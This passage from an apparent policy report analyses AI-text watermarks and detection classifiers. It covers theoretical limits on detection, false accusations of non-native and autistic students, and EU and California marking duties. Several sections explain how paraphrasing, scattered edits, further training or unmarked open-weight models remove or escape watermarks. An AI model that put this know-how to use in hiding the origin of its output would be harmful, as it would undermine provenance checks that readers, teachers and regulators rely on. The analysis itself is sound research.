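Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that there is an upper limit on how well any detector can do. The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between machine-written and human-written text. This distance is 0 if a model produces every passage exactly as often as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same passage. The best possible detector's AUC is at most

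1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, the limit on a detector's performance is 0.875, and at 0.1 it is 0.595, barely better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the distance to shrink as language models improved. A watermark makes the distance large again for anyone who holds the key, but they argued that a good enough paraphraser can bring the rewritten text close to ordinary human writing.

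The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how small the distance is, and its practical force depends on that. It also concerns the evidence in one passage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a reply by Chakraborty and colleagues, who argue that the best possible detector can always succeed with enough samples, provided some difference remains. Ten paraphrased essays may reveal a pattern that one would not. This helps a platform investigating a thousand posts from the same network, but not a teacher with a single essay.

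*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. A prompt usually has a huge number of good answers, and a detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of them. So someone who could turn a watermarked answer into an essentially random good one would almost certainly end up with one the detector doesn't flag.

The proof relies on three assumptions, which *Semantic Watermarking* summarises. The person trying to remove the watermark must be able to check whether a version is still good, and must be able to make changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A series of such changes must also lead fairly quickly to a typical good answer, a condition mathematicians call rapid mixing. The person doesn't need the key or access to the detector.

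These assumptions are plausible for a school essay on a familiar topic. They are less plausible for a tax opinion that the user couldn't have written and can't judge, or for a contract in which small changes of wording alter the meaning. The result shows that any watermark can be removed under these conditions, but not how much effort an ordinary person would need or whether most people will do it.

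Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that their detector works on any text that still contains an unbroken stretch of the model's output with enough entropy, which grows roughly in proportion to length. Someone can delete the rest of the answer or surround the stretch with new writing, and the detector will still find the watermark. No efficient test can distinguish the watermarked text from unmarked text without the key, so this robustness doesn't reduce the text's quality.

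The two results are compatible because a thorough paraphrase leaves no long stretch intact. Other guarantees also depend on what the person removing the mark can do. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, propose a scheme they call unremovable even when an adversary has most of the model. But no such scheme can stop someone who can produce equally good text without the marked model.

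### Images and audio

Image watermarks can lose far more of their signal than text watermarks and still be detected. The simple million-pixel watermark described earlier scored about 20. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area halves the score to about 10, still well above the 5.7 for an 800-token text, provided the detector can align the pattern with the remaining part of the picture.

Image and audio watermarks survive ordinary use much better than text watermarks, partly because people edit pictures and recordings less. Someone determined to remove them may still succeed, and the argument in *Watermarks in the Sand* applies to images as well as text.

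### Copying, editing and hiding

The rates that OpenAI and Mistral report for unedited text suggest that a detector has a good chance of catching someone who copies a few hundred words of ordinary prose. Detection rates are lower for shorter answers. Meta's TextSeal detected 63.3% of answers averaging about 150 tokens, across five languages, at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Detection after editing depends on where the changes are as well as how many there are. If a student rewrites only the last quarter of a 400-token ChatGPT essay, three-quarters of the signal survives. Given OpenAI's detection rate of 92% before editing, the detector would still catch about 68% of such essays. It caught only 17% when the same proportion of changes was spread throughout the text, because scattered changes break up many more runs of the model's wording.

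Someone who tries to hide the origin of a text will usually succeed. Li told 樊 that textGrain mainly guards against people who copy and paste text unchanged and is largely ineffective against careful rewriting. The detection rates of 2–9% after paraphrasing support this, and Aaronson admitted that removing such a watermark takes only "a little extra work".

The number of AI-written essays a school would catch therefore depends on how much its students edit them. Suppose 1,000 students hand in 400-token ChatGPT essays. Of these, 500 change nothing, 300 replace a tenth of the words, 150 replace a quarter and 50 paraphrase the whole text. If the detection rates are OpenAI's for the first three groups and 5% for the last, the detector would catch about 686 essays. If students learn about the detector and the groups become 200, 200, 300 and 300, it would catch about 382. A legislature setting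 a minimum detection rate would have to specify the length of the text and the amount of editing as well as the false positive rate.

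## Whether human writers are wrongly accused

A detector can harm an honest writer in two ways. It can flag text that no model touched, which is a false positive. It can also correctly find a provider's mark in text that a person wrote and a model only corrected or translated. Someone who sees that result may conclude that the model wrote the text. A provider can make false positives rarer by requiring stronger evidence, but that doesn't help a writer whose translated essay carries a strong, genuine mark.

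Most research on false accusations is about classifiers, which many schools already use and which judge text by its style. The text detectors that AI developers supply under the EU's rules look for watermarks, so opponents of requiring detectors can't just assume that these would wrongly accuse writers as often as classifiers do.

### The classifiers of 2023

OpenAI once offered a classifier that caught 26% of the AI-written text in the company's English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written text, according to Sacra's *OpenAI Pullback Enables GPTZero*. If a chatbot had written 200 of 1,000 essays, a tool with those rates would flag 52 of them, along with 72 of the 800 that students wrote themselves. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

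The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used classifiers on essays that people had written without AI. They compared 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the classifiers flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one classifier and 18 by all seven.

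Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to perplexity, a measure of how hard it is to predict the next word with a language model. Chatbots tend to write text with low perplexity, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. To test this explanation, the team asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the word choice of a native speaker. The share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even though the essays now contained a chatbot's wording. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The rise is weaker evidence because ChatGPT had reworded those essays too, so flagging them was no longer clearly wrong. The fall is stronger evidence that the classifiers respond to vocabulary more than to origin.

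The samples were small, and the two groups of students had different writing tasks and were probably different ages. Most of the classifiers relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old. Liang and colleagues acknowledged the small samples and the old model, and suggested watermarking as a possible way to avoid relying on perplexity.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The best commercial classifiers now wrongly flag human writing far less often. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three of them (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) with an open-source classifier, RoBERTa. The study covered 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels and résumés, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 brief. Pangram misclassified almost no medium-length or long passages, whether written by humans or AI. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 30–78% of human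 text, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*. All three commercial tools were less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, Chicago Booth reports.

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three companies' tools in June 2026 on 495 passages that 99 published authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction. A tool that wrongly flags 0.6% of human text would still make no errors in about one such test in twenty, so the results don't prove that Pangram and GPTZero never flag human writing. The passages also averaged five per author, which makes them weaker evidence than 495 passages by different authors would be.

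A much larger test supports the low figure for Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied it to 20,100 web pages from a control period and reports that it flagged only 2. An open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%. If the detectors performed the same on student essays as on these web pages, a school that used the free open model would make hundreds of times as many false accusations as one that paid for Pangram.

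Old academic writing gives a similar result. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015, and neither tool flagged any. On 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or Pangram may mistake their writing for AI more often, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

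The Oxford e-Research Centre points out that when teachers run detectors on student work, they have no way to verify the result. Researchers avoid this problem by testing detectors on text written before ChatGPT. But people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have picked up some of its habits since then, and tests on older text can't measure how often detectors now mistake these people's writing for a chatbot's.

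The risk of a false accusation also depends on how a school reads the output. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "mixed" or "human". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both tools rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted its less confident verdicts. Pangram's also rose sharply when they counted "mixed" labels. An admissions office that counts every "mixed" result as cheating could therefore treat many applicants unfairly, even with an accurate classifier.

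In *AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative* (May 2026), a University of Florida team called the commercial tools "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". In several of these tests, the tools missed AI text more often than they flagged human writing. The tools also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero contradicted Pangram on 118 of 1,000 articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labeled the article AI-generated and GPTZero labeled it human, so a reporter's reputation could depend on which tool an editor used.

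### Whether non-native writers still face a bias

The large gap that Liang and colleagues found has not reappeared in the best recent tests. *A flag is not a verdict*, an online training module, summarises a peer-reviewed 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, who ran four tools on 160 long papers that were human-written, AI-written, mixed or disguised. Non-native graduate students wrote the human papers before 2019, and three of the four tools flagged none of them. If the four groups were equal in size, only 40 papers were purely human, and a tool that wrongly flags 7% of human papers would still have a small chance of flagging none of the 40.

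In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, which they obtained from a professional editing company in both original and edited versions. On the originals from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate was 0.0% for Binoculars, 17% for MAGE, 93% for RoBERTa and 100% for the simplest statistical method. Because all the writers were non-native, these figures don't measure a gap between native and non-native writers, but they do show that some methods can handle non-native academic English and that others are useless for it.

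The paired versions also isolate the effect of style, because they have the same author and content and differ only in a human editor's changes to the wording. After editing, MAGE's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while that of another detector, LastDE+, rose from 20% to 27%. A student who pays for a human editor could therefore be less likely to be wrongly accused at a university that uses MAGE, but more likely at one that uses LastDE+.

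The original explanation doesn't hold in every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) compares 450 Czech essays by non-native speakers with 450 by native-speaking children. The non-native essays didn't have lower perplexity, and detectors from three families showed no systematic bias.

Other groups may still face a small disadvantage. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The choice of forum is only a rough indication of whether a writer is autistic, and few schools would choose such an old detector today. The result is therefore more a reason to test current tools on autistic writers than evidence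 against those tools.

The 61% figure does not describe Pangram or GPTZero in 2026, but it is too early to say the problem is solved, because none of these tests gave native and non-native students the same English assignment and ran a current commercial classifier on both. Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company whose AI detector many universities have used, reported a significant gap only for texts of under 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley, but that was the company's own finding.

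### Why a provider can choose a watermark's false positive rate

Unlike the makers of a classifier, a provider that watermarks its text can calculate its false positive rate in advance, because the key alone determines how unmarked text should score. In SynthID-Text, the method Anthropic adapted, each token has a 0 or a 1 for every round of the tournament. If the writer doesn't have the key, these digits behave like tosses of a fair coin. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the standard deviation of their average as √(1/(4*mn*)), for *m* rounds and *n* tokens.

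A 200-token passage with 30 rounds has 6,000 such digits. Their average should be 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.0065. If the provider accepts a 1% false positive rate, it flags passages that average above 0.515. To limit false positives to one in 100,000, it raises the threshold to about 0.528.

Non-native writers shouldn't do worse on this test, because the key doesn't depend on style. A common word such as "big" is as likely to carry a 1 as a rare word such as "capacious". Predictable wording makes watermarked text harder to detect, but it doesn't raise the expected score of text without a watermark. Goedecke, a software blogger, notes that people are much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark by accident.

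The calculation assumes that the digits are independent, and repetition breaks this assumption. If a text repeats every phrase once and the detector counts both copies, the chance variation in the average grows by a factor of √2, so a threshold meant for 1% false positives would produce about 5%. InfoQ reports that practitioners worry about such errors with boilerplate code and configuration files. A detector can largely prevent them by counting each repeated combination only once, as Meta's does.

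Shared phrases could also skew the scores of many essays at once. If a provider uses one key for years, "on the other hand" gets the same digits every time it follows the same words. Students who learned the same stock phrases from one textbook could then all score slightly high, or slightly low, depending on the key. This would result from the chance choice of key rather than a bias in the method, but only a test on real essays would reveal it.

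No outsider has published such a test of Claude's or ChatGPT's detector. OpenAI's 1% false positive rate is a target, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor its help page gives a rate. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, but educational organisations can apply to use it. An approved university could run 10,000 essays from before 2022 through it and compare the results for native and non-native speakers. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the detector should flag about 100 of them. Even if accidental flags are rare, someone might forge a mark on another person's writing, as United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* warns.

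### How false flags add up

Even a reliable 1% means different things in different schools. Take a detector that catches 80% of AI-made essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and give it 1,000 essays:

| AI-made essays among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 8 | 95% |
| 120 | 96 | about 9 | 92% |
| 30 | 24 | about 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 16 | about 10 | 62% |

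The middle rows use a survey that HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites. The share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. These are shares of students, not essays, so they match the rows only loosely. As cheating spreads, a teacher can put more trust in each flag, but an honest student's risk of a false flag on any one essay is still 1%.

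At a 1% false-positive rate, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. Northern Illinois University estimates that first-year students in the US write 22.35 million essays a year. If they all did their own work, the same rate would produce 223,500 false flags.

A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would produce only about 224 false accusations, but the detector would miss more cheating. OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would catch only about 14% of them at one in 100,000. For 400-token passages, the detection rate would fall from 92% to about 30%. A legislature that wanted very few false accusations would have to accept that detectors miss most short AI-written texts, or require a stronger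 watermark.

Checking for several companies' marks raises the risk of a false accusation. If an editor ran a human-written story through 100 independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one would flag it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

It is fair to assume that detectors for watermarks with separate keys make errors independently, but classifiers do not. If the errors of the seven classifiers tested in 2023 had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged about 3 of the 91 TOEFL essays at most, not 18. A teacher who checks an essay with a second classifier may therefore get the same wrong result, and a student with an unusual style may be wrongly flagged in one course after another.

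### Human writing that a model has improved

Anthropic stated in its August announcement that its watermark "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" Waters (2026) reports in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* that some users worried about how others would interpret marks left by editing, translation or formatting. Stan objects that Anthropic marks grammar fixes that the AI Act exempts, and adds that a watermark at the model level can't distinguish a full draft from a comma edit.

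Stan is right that Anthropic doesn't switch the watermark off for exempt uses. But the example of a comma overstates the danger, because a detector would rarely find the watermark in a text where Claude corrected only the punctuation.

Translation is a much better example for the critics, because the European Commission's final guidelines exempt it too, yet a translation of someone's own argument carries a full-strength mark. Many requests fall in between. If someone asks Claude to restructure a report, it rewrites the sentences, as United Nations University points out, whereas adding headings or converting the file may produce no new text to mark. Most users wouldn't expect the two requests to have different consequences.

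Classifiers also often flag human writing that AI has edited. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini improve the prose of the 2013–15 abstracts, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For the more recent abstracts, the figures were 80% and 49%. The team asked Gemini for better and more human-sounding prose, so it probably changed more than a student who wants only grammar help would allow. After the team ran AI-written versions through a commercial tool that disguises AI text, the two classifiers flagged fewer than 4%. A student who openly uses permitted AI help may therefore run a greater risk of being flagged than one who uses a tool to hide it.

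This reverses the 2023 finding by Liang and colleagues that non-native writers could avoid most false flags by having ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary. Writers who do this now may cause Pangram to flag an essay it would otherwise have passed, and may also add a watermark.

The percentage of AI text that a detector reports can also mislead teachers. Lucky Atamhenwan tested Turnitin on 81 sample essays with different amounts of AI text and found that it may overstate minor use and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). These errors would make it hard for a university to use the tool to enforce a policy that allows minor AI use but punishes heavy use.

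### What happened to people who were accused

In July 2025 the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published summaries of four complaints by students whose universities had accused them of using AI. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* recounts that the ombudsman upheld three of the complaints fully or in part, and that three of the four came from international or second-language students.

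One student, who spoke English as a second language, told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint and noted that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In another case, the university didn't show an international student the evidence before the hearing and dismissed the student's explanation about Grammarly, a writing assistant. The ombudsman upheld that complaint in full.

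A third student, who is autistic, received a penalty before the university reconsidered and cleared the student. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which the university also found to be human-written. Repeated false flags are what we would expect if the software's errors depend on writing style, though a single case can't show how common such errors are.

A student whose complaint was upheld may still have used AI. In the first two cases, the ombudsman criticised how the universities handled the evidence. Even a perfectly accurate detector would not have ensured that students saw the file before a hearing or were told the rules on Grammarly. Better detection tools would have helped the autistic student most.

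Surveys, which rely on people's own accounts, suggest that false accusations are not rare. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* drew on interviews with a dozen students and 11 teachers, and found undergraduates spending a lot of time on ways to defend their work in case they were accused, a burden that falls even on students who never face a hearing.

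According to Aformeziem, UCLA and UC San Diego dropped Turnitin's AI detection in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. Other universities kept the software, and Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using its scores as their main evidence. Kundizeza, a professional writer whose work was flagged, kept the Caine Prize only after a month-long investigation of drafts and timestamps. A student with a deadline and no saved drafts would have found it much harder to answer the same flag.

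### Whether official detectors would replace classifiers

T. J. Thomson of RMIT University told Information Age that watermarks are "much more precise and reliable for a particular AI model" than general-purpose detectors. If teachers checked for watermarks instead of using these detectors, fewer students would be accused because of their writing style alone.

A watermark detector is at a disadvantage against Pangram's classifier because it recognises only one company's models, while Pangram's covers them all. Publishing platforms are also starting to build in classifiers. Axios mentions that Substack, a newsletter platform, has added Pangram's. And as Charles Knight argued in a comment on Aformeziem's article, universities rely on take-home essays because they are cheap to run, so demand for a quick check that covers every model won't disappear when a better but narrower watermark detector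 arrives.

Official detectors are therefore more likely to be used alongside classifiers than to replace them, and their effect on wrongful accusations depends on how schools combine the results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 essays come from ChatGPT, and a classifier and OpenAI's detector each catch 80% of those essays and wrongly flag 1% of the human-written ones. Their errors should be nearly independent, since the classifier measures style and the detector tests for a keyed pattern. If the school accuses a student only when both tools flag an essay, it will catch about 13 cheats and accuse almost no honest students, so about 99% of its accusations will be right. If it accuses a student when either tool flags an essay, it will catch about 19 cheats but also accuse about 19 honest students.

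The same legally required detector could therefore reduce or increase false accusations, depending on the rules schools adopt for using it. Requiring both a watermark detector and a classifier to flag an essay would still not protect a student who had used Claude to translate their own work, because the translation would carry Claude's watermark and the classifier might well recognise Claude's style too. To show that the work was theirs, the student would need an earlier draft in the original language and a teacher willing to read it.

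## Whether open-weight models escape the duty

A text watermark comes from the software that chooses each token, not from the model itself. A company that publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, releases only the model. People who download it choose tokens with their own software, which normally has no watermarking key. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls most work on text watermarks "fundamentally inapplicable" to open models.

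Signed metadata has a similar weakness. A system that signs pictures on a user's own computer needs the signing key on that computer, where the user may be able to copy it. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues therefore exempts signatories from keeping the key confidential when local use makes that impossible.

Unmarked open models mattered less when they wrote noticeably worse than closed ones. Gloaguen and colleagues noted that by early 2025 the latest versions of open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek had nearly overtaken the best closed ones. Someone who switches to an unmarked open model may therefore lose little quality.

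### Who must mark the output in the EU

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 50. A company that releases a complete open-source image generator must mark its output and make it detectable, even if the generator is free. A developer that releases only an open-source model's weights has no duty under Article 50, because the European Commission treats a model that isn't yet part of a working system as a component. The Commission only encourages such developers to build in marking. For models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, the Commission says marking may be one of the measures a developer takes under a separate duty to reduce that risk.

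The duty falls on whoever turns the weights into a product:

| What happens | Who must mark the output |
|---|---|
| A developer releases a complete open-source system | The developer |
| A developer releases only the weights | Nobody yet |
| A company builds a chatbot on the weights and offers it under its own name | That company |
| A company retrains someone else's system and offers the result under its own name | That company, while the first provider stays responsible for the original |
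| A person runs the weights at home for private purposes | In practice, nobody |

A regulator might argue that the person in the last row has become a system provider, but it could hardly check what people run at home.

It is less clear whether the duty falls on a host, a company that runs an open model on its servers and sells access to it. A host that offers a chatbot under its own name is a provider. If it only sells access to businesses that build their own products on the model, each of those businesses is probably the provider, but only the host can add a watermark while the model generates text. The guidelines let a business rely on a watermark added further up the supply chain, but the business is still responsible if that watermark is inadequate.

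### How the Code dropped its rule for open weights

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) would have closed part of the gap by requiring signatories that released open-weight models to build a mark into the weights during training, so that products based on them produced marked output from the start. The draft's glossary called the security of such marks "inherently limited", because anyone who has the model also has the key in some form.

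The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) made voluntary any measures the drafters thought went beyond the AI Act, and from then on the Code only encouraged model-level marking. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content EU publishes code of practice* (2026) calls this a significant change but notes that it fits Article 50, which applies to systems. A voluntary code could hardly have imposed a duty that is not in the Act.

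The final Code also requires less of open-source developers in their licences. Other signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks. A developer that uses an open-source licence only has to say in its documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

### California's rules for licensees and hosting sites

California wrote its rule for licensees in 2024 and its rule for hosting sites in 2025, before SB 1000 rewrote the marking duty that both depend on. Neither rule affects text, because the marks they protect are only for images, video and audio.

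California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a provider that licensed its system to another company to include a contract term obliging the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden mark. If the provider learned that a licensee had altered the system so that it could no longer add the mark, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system. A court could order a licensee that kept using it to stop and to pay legal fees, but the $5,000 penalty applied to the provider.

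National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) summarises the trigger as a licensee "not including the required disclosures", but the statute applied only if the licensee had made the system incapable of marking. It did not cover a licensee that kept the marking feature but switched it off.

These rules suit a company with a few dozen business customers. A developer that lets anyone download its weights doesn't know who most of its licensees are, and revoking a licence doesn't delete the copies. Open-source licences also normally let people modify the software as they like, which is hard to reconcile with a contract that forbids one particular modification.

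The 2025 amendment covers sites that offer a generative AI system's code or weights for download to Californians. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required marks. The amendment sets no minimum size for the sites, so a university page with one image model would count. It also lists the violators for whom each day is a separate violation, but hosting sites aren't on the list, so a site might owe a single $5,000 penalty where a provider would owe $5,000 a day.

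The word "knowingly" could weaken the rule further, because a site that never tests its models is less likely to know that one of them lacks a mark. Even a site that tests them can confirm only what the system does as supplied.

### Building the mark into the weights

If the model itself made certain words more likely, its text would carry a watermark no matter who ran it. Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, do this in the model's last layer, which gives every token a score. They change each score by a small random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation ε. These numbers are the key. To check a text, the detector adds up the numbers for each distinct token in it.

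Suppose ε is 0.5. A token whose number is +0.5 becomes about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose number is zero, and one whose number is −0.5 becomes about 0.61 times as likely. If the model always had a huge choice of equally good tokens, the numbers of the tokens it picked would average ε², or 0.25. The numbers in a text with 100 distinct tokens would then total about 25. In unmarked text they would total about zero, with a standard deviation of 5, so *z* for the marked text would be about 5. Real text is more predictable, so its signal is weaker.

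The favoured tokens never change, unlike those on a green list, so a student who often uses many of them could score high in one essay after another.

Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark would spoil the model's writing. Removal takes a change nearly √*n* times as large as the one that added the mark, where *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary (√*n* is about 224 for 50,000 tokens). The proof assumes that the person altering the model knows little about the original weights beyond what the marked ones reveal. This assumption fails for a model whose unmarked weights are already public, so a law requiring such marks could work only for future models.

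The guarantee for text is also limited to changes to the constants in the last layer, and the text must be varied enough. At ε = 0.3, the guarantee is meaningful only for texts with more than about 125 distinct tokens, but most of the team's test answers had fewer than 100.

The experiments used two small models from 2022. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of answers of about 300 tokens, at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. When the team made random changes to the marked scores as large as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With changes twice as large and ε at 1, the detector still caught at least half the answers, though another model rated the writing at zero out of 100.

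### Whether the marks last through further training

People adapt open models by compressing them to fit smaller computers, merging them with other models or training them on their own material. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence that such changes are common. They tested the watermarks available in early 2025 against these changes. Most watermarks withstood some of the changes, but the team judged none durable. They counted the scheme by Christ and colleagues as not durable in current models because it needs a component that prominent open models lack.

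Later schemes do better, but further training is still a problem. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a mark that withstands paraphrase and further training better than earlier ones. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested it on two models with 7 billion parameters each. After the models were compressed or had 30% of their weights deleted, the detector still caught 86–95% of texts. After 500 steps of further training, it caught 29% of texts from one model and 12% from the other. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so the detector would probably do better on a full essay if some of the signal survived.

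*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a detection rate of 70% after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500, at a false positive rate of 5%. The best earlier methods reached 48% and 23%. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them from a model that someone has trained for 1,500 steps. The detector would correctly flag 37 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so most of its flags would be false.

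*MarkTune* (2025) tries to make watermarks easier to detect without lowering text quality, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive model merging.

Marks in the weights may also protect human writers less well against being falsely flagged. OpenStamp's detector compares how likely each token is under the marked model and under the original, which the developer keeps private. If the marked model gives a token a probability of 30% and the original gives it 20%, the token adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the score. With a threshold of 6.9, the detector would flag by chance at most one in 1,000 texts from the original model. That guarantee doesn't cover human writing, because people don't draw their words from the original model. Shekhar and colleagues found no false positives in 500 texts per model, but those texts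 also came from the original models.

With current techniques, a mark in the weights would survive mainly in products that use an open model unchanged or compressed. If a travel company trains the model on its brochures and the mark fades, the AI Act makes the company responsible for adding another, which it can do while the model generates text.

### One model, a hundred hosts

Even if every host complies, readers face the problem Hof describes, in which a hundred companies run the same open model with different keys. One website could run all the checks, but the false positives would add up. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each host's detector could wrongly flag only about one text in 10,000. If each watermark were as strong as OpenAI's appears to be, and the scores followed a bell curve, this stricter threshold would cut the detection rate from 80% to about 29% for 200-token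 texts, and from 92% to about 50% for 400-token texts.

Sharing one key among the hosts would avoid the repeated tests. But Hof points out that a leaked key makes every result doubtful, because people can then remove the mark or add it to human writing. If each of the hundred hosts had a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A strong enough mark in the weights would also give all the hosts the same signal, with no work on their part. The Code's options for connecting separate detectors could spare readers the search if the hosts take part.

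Nobody seems to know how many hosts there are. Hof compared two public lists, found they overlapped by only about half, and thought there were probably hundreds. Each host can decide for every request whether to add a watermark.

If some hosts of an open-weight model don't mark its output, a negative detector result is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose the model wrote 500 of 1,000 texts and people wrote the rest, and that the combined detectors catch 80% of marked texts and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If every host marks, the model wrote about 17% of the texts that aren't flagged. If the hosts responsible for half of its output don't mark, it wrote about 38% of them.

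### Whether the gap defeats the duty

Gloaguen and colleagues warned in 2025 that if open models kept catching up with closed ones, malicious users could avoid any watermarked service by using an open model instead. A propaganda operation with its own servers can now do this. Rules for chatbots or model hosts won't reach such an operation, and watermarks built into a model's weights won't stop a group that can train its own model.

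The opposing argument is that most people will keep using hosted services, where a company can add the mark. The memory requirements of the largest models support this. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, so most people who want such a model have to use someone else's computers. A company that offers one to people in the EU must normally mark its text. But smaller models do run on laptops, and they are good enough for a student to produce a passable essay.

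The share of AI-generated content that comes from hosted closed models would be useful evidence, but good figures are hard to find. Download counts are a poor substitute because one download by a host may serve a million people, while a hobbyist may download ten models and use none. The protests over Claude's watermark are only weak evidence, since Anthropic saw no overall rise in cancellations in the first few days.

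How much detection suffers when people switch to unmarked models depends on who switches as well as how many do. In the earlier example of 1,000 ChatGPT essays, the detector caught about 686. If the 200 students who edited most heavily had used an unmarked model instead, the detector would have caught only 28 fewer, because it was already missing most of their essays. If 200 of the students who changed nothing had switched, perhaps because a free app ran an unmarked model, it would have caught 184 fewer.

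The gap therefore does little further harm to a detector meant to catch careless copying, as long as ordinary apps and hosts mark their output. But it defeats a duty meant to stop determined deceivers or to let people assume that unmarked text was written by a person. Regulators would do more to help catch careless copying by pursuing popular apps that run open models without marking the output than by trying to control the weights.

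### Whether the duty would discourage open release

A developer that publishes weights can't control what others do with them, and may earn nothing from their use. If the law held it responsible for marks that disappear when someone else trains the model further, it might reasonably decide to keep the model closed. If the law required it to mark the weights with a scheme like OpenStamp's, it couldn't publish the original model, which researchers might want to study, and would have to run two models for every text it checked.

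The first draft of the Code would have placed such a burden only on companies that chose to sign, so a developer could have declined and competed against the signatories' marked models with an unmarked one.

The EU's final rules put little pressure on developers who publish only weights, but a small team that releases a complete free chatbot must mark its output and provide a means of detection. The team could avoid both duties by publishing the weights without the chat program, though its users would then be less likely to get marked text. An exemption for small non-commercial projects would remove the incentive to leave out the chat program, but it would also cover free voice-cloning tools.

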